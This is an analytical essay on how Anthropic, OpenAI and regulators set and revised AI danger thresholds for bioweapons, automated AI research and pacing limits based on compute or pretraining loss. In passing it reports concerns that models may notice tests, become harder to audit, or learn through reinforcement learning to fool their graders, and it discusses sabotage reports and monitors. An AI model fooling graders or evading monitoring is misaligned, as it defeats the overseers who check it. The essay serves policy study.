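Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: the lower covers help with known types of weapon, and the higher covers help with novel ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

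Earlier tests for the most serious biological dangers show why such doubts are reasonable. In 2025 Anthropic used a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score around 10 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 percent and Opus 4 scored 45 percent. Nobody knew what score would indicate danger, so Anthropic treated a result similar to the previous model's as weak reassurance. The company acknowledged that models could cross a threshold gradually without anyone noticing, because each may look much like the one before it.

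A single release could also remove several of the reasons for judging a model to be below the higher threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, lists Anthropic's reasons for placing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, below it. The model set poor priorities, tended to overcomplicate experiments, and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. These weaknesses may be closely related. A model that learned to recognize a workable plan might also simplify its designs and choose better priorities. No one can run an equivalent of the Boston trial either, because it would require a group of weapons scientists and a control group of the same quality.

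### Why these thresholds led to action

The rule about doubt mattered most in Anthropic's case. In May 2025 the company had no proof that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice, but its rule did not require proof, so the safeguards were in place on the day of release. The best experiment on the question appeared nine months later, with Opus 4 among its models, and found no significant difference on its main outcome. If the rule had required proof, Anthropic could still be waiting to add the safeguards.

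OpenAI reached a similar result by a less dependable process. Under its framework, the company should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but it decides by overall judgment whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI judged cautiously in July 2025, but the same wording would have allowed it to cite the missing evidence and release ChatGPT agent as it had released o3.

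If a company treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule the danger out, model after model can end up in the same category. The category then no longer distinguishes a model that might help a novice slightly from one that would help a great deal. The next warning has to come from the higher threshold, whose tests are weaker.

The response was also cheap. Anthropic estimated that its classifiers would add only "moderate" computing costs, and most customers would seldom notice the classifiers because they block such a narrow range of subjects. At that cost, even a small probability of catastrophe justifies using them. Monitoring can cost more. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new system in 2026 at about 20 percent, but a company can pay that and still sell its product.

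At OpenAI's higher level, "Critical," the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for such a model. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026, for cybersecurity rather than biology, according to its *Path to Astra*. By then it was already rewriting the framework, and it described the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model. This may have been consistent with the original rule, since specifying safeguards was the condition for ending a halt. But a company has more reason to revisit a rule that requires it to halt development than one that only requires it to switch on a filter.

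The harm in biology is also unusually clear. Almost no legitimate customer needs step-by-step help with a weapon that could start a pandemic, so a developer loses little business by refusing to provide it. Anthropic could also exempt trusted researchers from some of the blocks. In cybersecurity, legitimate requests are harder to separate from harmful ones, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

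These cases can't show which of the three conditions was essential, because biology had all three. The cut scores seem to have mattered least. Anthropic published cut scores, but its most direct measure of uplift fell on the acceptable side. OpenAI acted without stating a cut score for High in its biology results.

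## What happened when AI began to speed up AI research?

Anthropic could respond to reaching its biology threshold with filters and tighter security. Reaching its threshold for automated AI research required much more, because AI that helps build better AI could bring every other dangerous capability sooner than anyone had planned for. Anthropic first wrote this threshold in October 2024 and revised it four times. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold.

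| Version of the policy | Date | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
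| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, of overall AI progress and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or "double the rate of progress," observed or expected, plausibly because of AI |

R&D stands for research and development. Effective scaling means growth in the computing power behind a model, adjusted upward for methods that get more out of the same chips.

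### Two levels with two responses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the previous year's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It no longer named the tests for deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The threshold for AI research therefore specified a capability and a response from the start, but no fixed test. It did define dramatic acceleration as a year in which effective computing power grew, or was on course to grow, as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024.

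In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research and development in two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the split and set different requirements for each level. A model at the first level, AI R&D-4, could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would need to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. A model at AI R&D-5 could dramatically accelerate AI research. This level required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which is meant to stop governments from stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case as well.

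This was a sensible design because the fairly easy response required at the lower level would give the company time to prepare the harder one. Anthropic also named a test for ruling out both levels, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company made the split months before it had trouble ruling out either level, so it was not reacting to an awkward result.

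### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sixteen employees

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. One test required it to rewrite a piece of low-level code to run faster. Anthropic had set a threshold of a 300-fold speedup, which it considered equivalent to about 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new harness, more than twice its result with Anthropic's standard one.

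Anthropic concluded that the tests could no longer rule anything out, and based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. On the main question, none of the 16 thought that better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They also estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent. The median estimate was 100 percent, or about twice as much work done.

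On February 10 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like."

Setting the tests aside was reasonable, since passing a rule-out test leaves the question open. But Anthropic then had to rely heavily on the survey. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample, a result of zero is compatible with up to about 17 percent of the research staff believing that the model could replace a junior colleague. Zero is also easy to interpret, and it isn't obvious what Anthropic would have concluded if three respondents had said yes.

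METR (2026) raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's first risk report, also from February. That report relied on a staff survey too. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the case also rested on internal test suites and monitoring that the public could not see.

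Anthropic had mostly asked whether AI could replace researchers. METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it. METR later estimated that something like this was already happening.

By then, however, Anthropic was already doing most of what it would have had to do if Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had adopted the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 because of biological risks. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, before it had the results for Opus 4.6, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. These reports cover much of what an affirmative case would have covered, and Anthropic published the one for Opus 4.6 with its February 10 announcement. AI R&D-5, by contrast, would have required a slow and costly response.

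### The end of the pause commitment

Two weeks after the announcement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the old policy included a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge.

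Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest requirements into the industry list and wrote that it could not commit to following that list unilaterally. It also promised two new kinds of document. One is a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments" but public targets against which Anthropic grades its own progress. The other is a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

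When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it retained a promise to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. The promise doesn't apply when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one that worried Anthropic during the rewrite.

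The company's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had argued for if-then commitments, had since joined Anthropic and supported the change. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

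Mowshowitz, one of the critics, noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the promises. In a follow-up, he wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle was flexibility.

Anthropic can answer part of this criticism. It had always kept the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This explanation was therefore on record before the evidence. But Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." It gave up the pause because it expected a race with careless competitors, and it did so when it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached its own thresholds. The argument about competitors may well be right, and it doesn't depend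 on the Opus 4.6 results, but an outsider still can't tell how much those results influenced the decision.

Two less noticed changes bear more directly on the threshold. First, by February 24 Anthropic had removed the AI R&D-4 level, which it had found so hard to rule out on February 10. It kept the substance of that level in a separate entry on sabotage by AI systems, which calls for a similar argument about misaligned models.

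The second change was in how Anthropic treated doubt. Version 2.2 kept the rule that had led the company to put safeguards on Claude Opus 4, which was to treat a threshold as crossed if it couldn't rule that out. In version 3.0, the research threshold is reached when "we determine that a model could" double the pace of progress, so Anthropic had to reach a positive finding first. This revision looks the worst timed of them all, since it came just after the company had said that doubt was growing.

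### What it takes to double progress

In April Anthropic clarified that, in the new definition, compressing two years of progress into one means doubling the pace at which AI improves. Readers had pointed out that it might instead mean only doubling how much each researcher gets done.

The choice of reading mattered because the typical respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey already reported doubled productivity. On the looser reading, Anthropic might have had to consider the threshold met in February. The clarification in favor of the stricter reading came after the survey, but it was fair. That reading fits the original words better and agrees with the 2024 figure, which was also about overall growth.

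Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example that shows how much more the stricter reading requires. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of growth into one, so effective computing power must grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year, an improvement that would normally take three years.

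*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation to the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She assumes that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, and that the rate of discovering better methods is proportional to √(researchers' labor × computing power for experiments). Without more computing power, a company would then need *r*² times as much labor to make discovery *r* times as fast, which here means 4 to 9 times as much. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that AI would by now have to make each researcher about ten times as fast.

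Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on weighting labor and experiments equally. She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, although METR had already warned against relying on such reports. Still, her argument explains why people at a company could feel that AI had transformed their work for months before the company's overall progress came close to doubling.

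The July revision was more substantial. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, so that further acceleration seems likely. To count as twice the normal rate, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

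Anthropic said people had asked about a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas have become scarce, so that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and in this example the existing trend might simply continue.

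That is a good reason, based on the threshold's original purpose, but the timing was poor. The revision took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of July 15. By then the company presumably had much of the data it would use to judge whether it had crossed the threshold, and the revision removed one of the ways it might have done so. If Anthropic had made the same change in April, when it was already editing the definition, nobody would have had reason to wonder whether the data influenced it.

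### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, as it had in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by someone who read the full report, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

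In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2." METR read the private version as well, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

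The public wording was accurate as far as it went. But nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2 percent, and readers would hardly have guessed that the company thought it might already have crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Under version 2.2's rule about doubt, a plausible crossing would have required a response.

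Despite its faults, the report gave outsiders something to check. Mowshowitz had been one of the sharpest critics of the policy that introduced these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of them, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger project in which its staff studied Anthropic from the inside between August 12 and October 29. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

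The main measure was a capabilities index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, and places all the models on one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the rate of progress by this measure has doubled.

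| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace | |
|---|---|
| Best estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

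METR offered two explanations for the estimate that includes other developers, the most awkward of these numbers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply as well to messier work. However, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

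METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason given the study's subject, but it leaves the public with only the index and METR's word for the rest. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report may not settle the question.

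METR's terms with Anthropic had at least improved by November. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR produced in October, relied only on the company's written report. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. For the November study, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR saw far more material for the November study than for the October review, but could publish a smaller share of it.

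In their METR review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but less because of safeguards than because the models were not yet capable enough. If capabilities are growing twice as fast, that reason will stop applying sooner.

### The wording of the securities filing

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a US company to describe its risks in a filing called an S-1. Companies word these filings carefully because misleading statements can lead to lawsuits. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR published its study on November 5. The next day, Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

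In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress," rather than on what it had observed from current models.

One reason the company might prefer to rely on expectation is that METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 2, and a clearer observation could take months. The evidence that the speed-up would reach 2 was stronger than the evidence that it already had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, traces how the published estimates rose during the autumn. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card for a smaller model put it at about 1.7, and METR then estimated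 1.9. Part of that rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so research may not have sped up by that much in six weeks. But Anthropic had also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

Informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz finds it strange that METR and others were surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating.

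Anthropic had included expected progress in its definition before any of these autumn figures appeared, and had first said in 2024 that a projected doubling would count. So the clause that took effect was one of the oldest parts of the threshold, and Anthropic applied it during a share sale, when doing so was inconvenient. A threshold that can be met by expected progress also leaves some time to prepare, but outsiders can't check the expectation. Anthropic could probably have defended either announcing the crossing in August or waiting until the new year.

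### What the crossing set in motion

Version 3.4 attaches several plans to the threshold. Anthropic will fund unconventional research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from its own models and staff. It will test Claude's behavior systematically, and it aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These plans are worthwhile, but most were under way before November, so they aren't a new response that began when the threshold was crossed. Anthropic had announced the launch of its security projects in April, for example.

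Two of Anthropic's duties depend on whether a model crosses the threshold. The company must get a full outside review if a risk report covers such a model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Its promises to delay in certain competitive situations also apply to such a model. The November finding makes both duties harder to apply, because it concerned expected progress rather than a current model. The delay promises also cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop," but the review duty doesn't, so the company could argue that it doesn't have to get a review yet.

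The second edition of the policy would have asked for considerably more.

| | Version 2.2, AI R&D-5 | Version 3.4, automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least ASL-4, against theft by governments | Research projects on security; a comparable standard is only a recommendation to the industry |
| Argument that the model is safe | An affirmative case, expected but not yet required | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
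| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment of such models | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |

Under the older version, Anthropic would have had to reach the ASL-4 security standard before training or deploying a model at this level. If its security had fallen short in November, it would have had to stop or revise the policy in front of its investors and critics. It had removed that requirement nine months earlier. People who think pausing alone would have been useless can regard the change as foresight, while those who think the pledge was meant for this situation will see a commitment that Anthropic kept only until doing so was about to become difficult.

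Anthropic did slow down somewhat. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

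Version 3.4 of the policy did not require the delay or the 14-day wait as a response to crossing the threshold. Amodei said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Formally, both steps fall under Anthropic's freedom to pause whenever it saw fit, which it had spelled out in April. The 14-day wait does address the danger that the threshold describes, since it briefly keeps each new model from helping to build the next one. But Anthropic could also choose to stop slowing down, and it had not said in advance how long it should do so after crossing the threshold.

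Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance, estimated in December that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In his post, Amodei also outlined a law that would make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic had set for itself.

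## Can a single number serve as the trigger?

Amodei's proposed waiting period would begin when a developer had a much stronger model than its last one, so someone would have to decide how much stronger is enough. A number chosen in advance could settle that. People can argue for months about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, but a limit on the number of operations used in training leaves them much less to argue about. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly think a developer would find a concrete limit on perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

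A number loses this advantage if people can measure it only roughly. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was already a number, a factor of 2, and in August the company could not tell whether its progress was above or below it. Computing operations are much easier to count, but the count is hard to connect to any particular danger. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as a shared limit in November 2026, is somewhere between them.

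### Training compute

A developer can estimate the computing in a training run before starting it. The usual approximation for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

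Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

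California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

The two laws count computing differently. In California, developers add up the computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for outputs that score well) or other material modification. The recital that explains the European figure also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI system. After its first training run, the example model is at nine times the European threshold and just under the Californian one. Reinforcement learning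 that added 20 percent would bring the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is over the Californian threshold.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted everything that California counts, most of those models were not frontier models under California law, so the reporting duty for each new frontier model did not apply to them. Anthropic would still have its duties as a company, because training one model above the line makes it a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that it has trained at least one. The disclosure by itself changes little in Europe, because a model can be well below 10²⁶ operations and still exceed the 10²⁵ threshold there.

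Kaplan added that public estimates of how much computing these models used had usually been too high. So the figure is hard to dispute only for someone who can see the developer's records.

He also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods, which is a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. In the example in Anthropic's own policy, methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and soon afterward less than even the European threshold. Compute thresholds are used to rule models out, on the assumption that a model with little training is unlikely to be dangerous, and more efficient methods steadily weaken that assumption. The Commission can amend its figure, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every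 year from 2027.

### Pretraining loss

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate." The tester does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

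loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, that token adds 0.69 to the total before averaging. A token the model predicted with certainty adds nothing. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so either figure can be calculated from the other.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its record of this figure for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training it to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' many techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If he is right, loss should track general ability whatever techniques come later.

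OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is close to 50 percent. He also expected models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when they were being tested.

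He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down.

There may not be much time to agree on a trigger. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Both rates come from only a handful of models.

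Pachocki's proposal specifies more than Etzioni's canaries did, but it leaves out the exact limit and the text everyone would use to measure it. The claim about danger is also thin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the next ones would be and that "we may not be testing for them today." This uncertainty is a fair reason to want a general measure, since a virology test can't reveal a danger unrelated to virology, but it also means that nobody can say what harm a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

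Larsen and colleagues list four drawbacks that Pachocki himself conceded. Losses are hard to compare across companies, nobody can tell from a loss figure which particular danger to guard against, the figure leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The floor is above zero, because even a perfect predictor could not guess every arbitrary name that a programmer chose.

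### One text, two tokenizers

The first difficulty in comparing companies is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose Model A and Model B assign the same overall probability to a 5,000-byte text, each with a total loss of 1,000 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). They predict the text equally well, but A's tokenizer cuts it into 1,250 tokens and B's cuts it into 1,400.

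| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,000 nats | 1,000 nats |
| Tokens | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the limit is 0.75 per token, B has crossed it and A hasn't, even though they are equally good. B's developer could also get back above the limit by switching to longer tokens, without making the model less capable. A limit on loss per byte avoids both problems.

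David Manheim pointed out a real case of this on the day of OpenAI's post, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They were right about the adjustment, but it solves only part of the problem, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, and said that outsiders could compare how steeply the two curves fall but not their values.

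Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily write a shared test text. Leaks would matter less than for an ordinary benchmark, because a model that has already seen the text gets a lower loss, which brings its developer closer to the limit.

Comparisons within one company can also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact of measurement, and objected that a test on code favors recent models because developers now train them on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact but notes that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data.

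### Progress after pretraining

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he had three objections to using it as the basis for a limit, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index.

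| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher because OpenAI had trained it to reason through problems. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model on this index. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

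Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the figure by changing how they organize training or format the test. He argued that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to fool whoever is grading it.

In their AI Futures Project paper, Larsen and colleagues reply that this kind of objection shows the proposal is incomplete. They agree that further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. But they think a limit on loss would still slow progress, and that companies could add other limits once they had accepted one.

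Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% ... as fast as the open weight frontier*, made a first estimate of how much a fixed loss would slow progress. He used loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and release date to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. All were models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress would have continued under a fixed loss, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which partly answers Ord's objection about code.

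Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because his data come from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. Under a cap, they would put more effort into the part that was still allowed.

A cap would also leave an overhang of progress that companies have discovered but not used. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods that the cap stopped them from applying to a large model. Capabilities could then jump when the cap ended or if someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues respond that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the later jump outweighs the time gained. They would like the proposal much better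 if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

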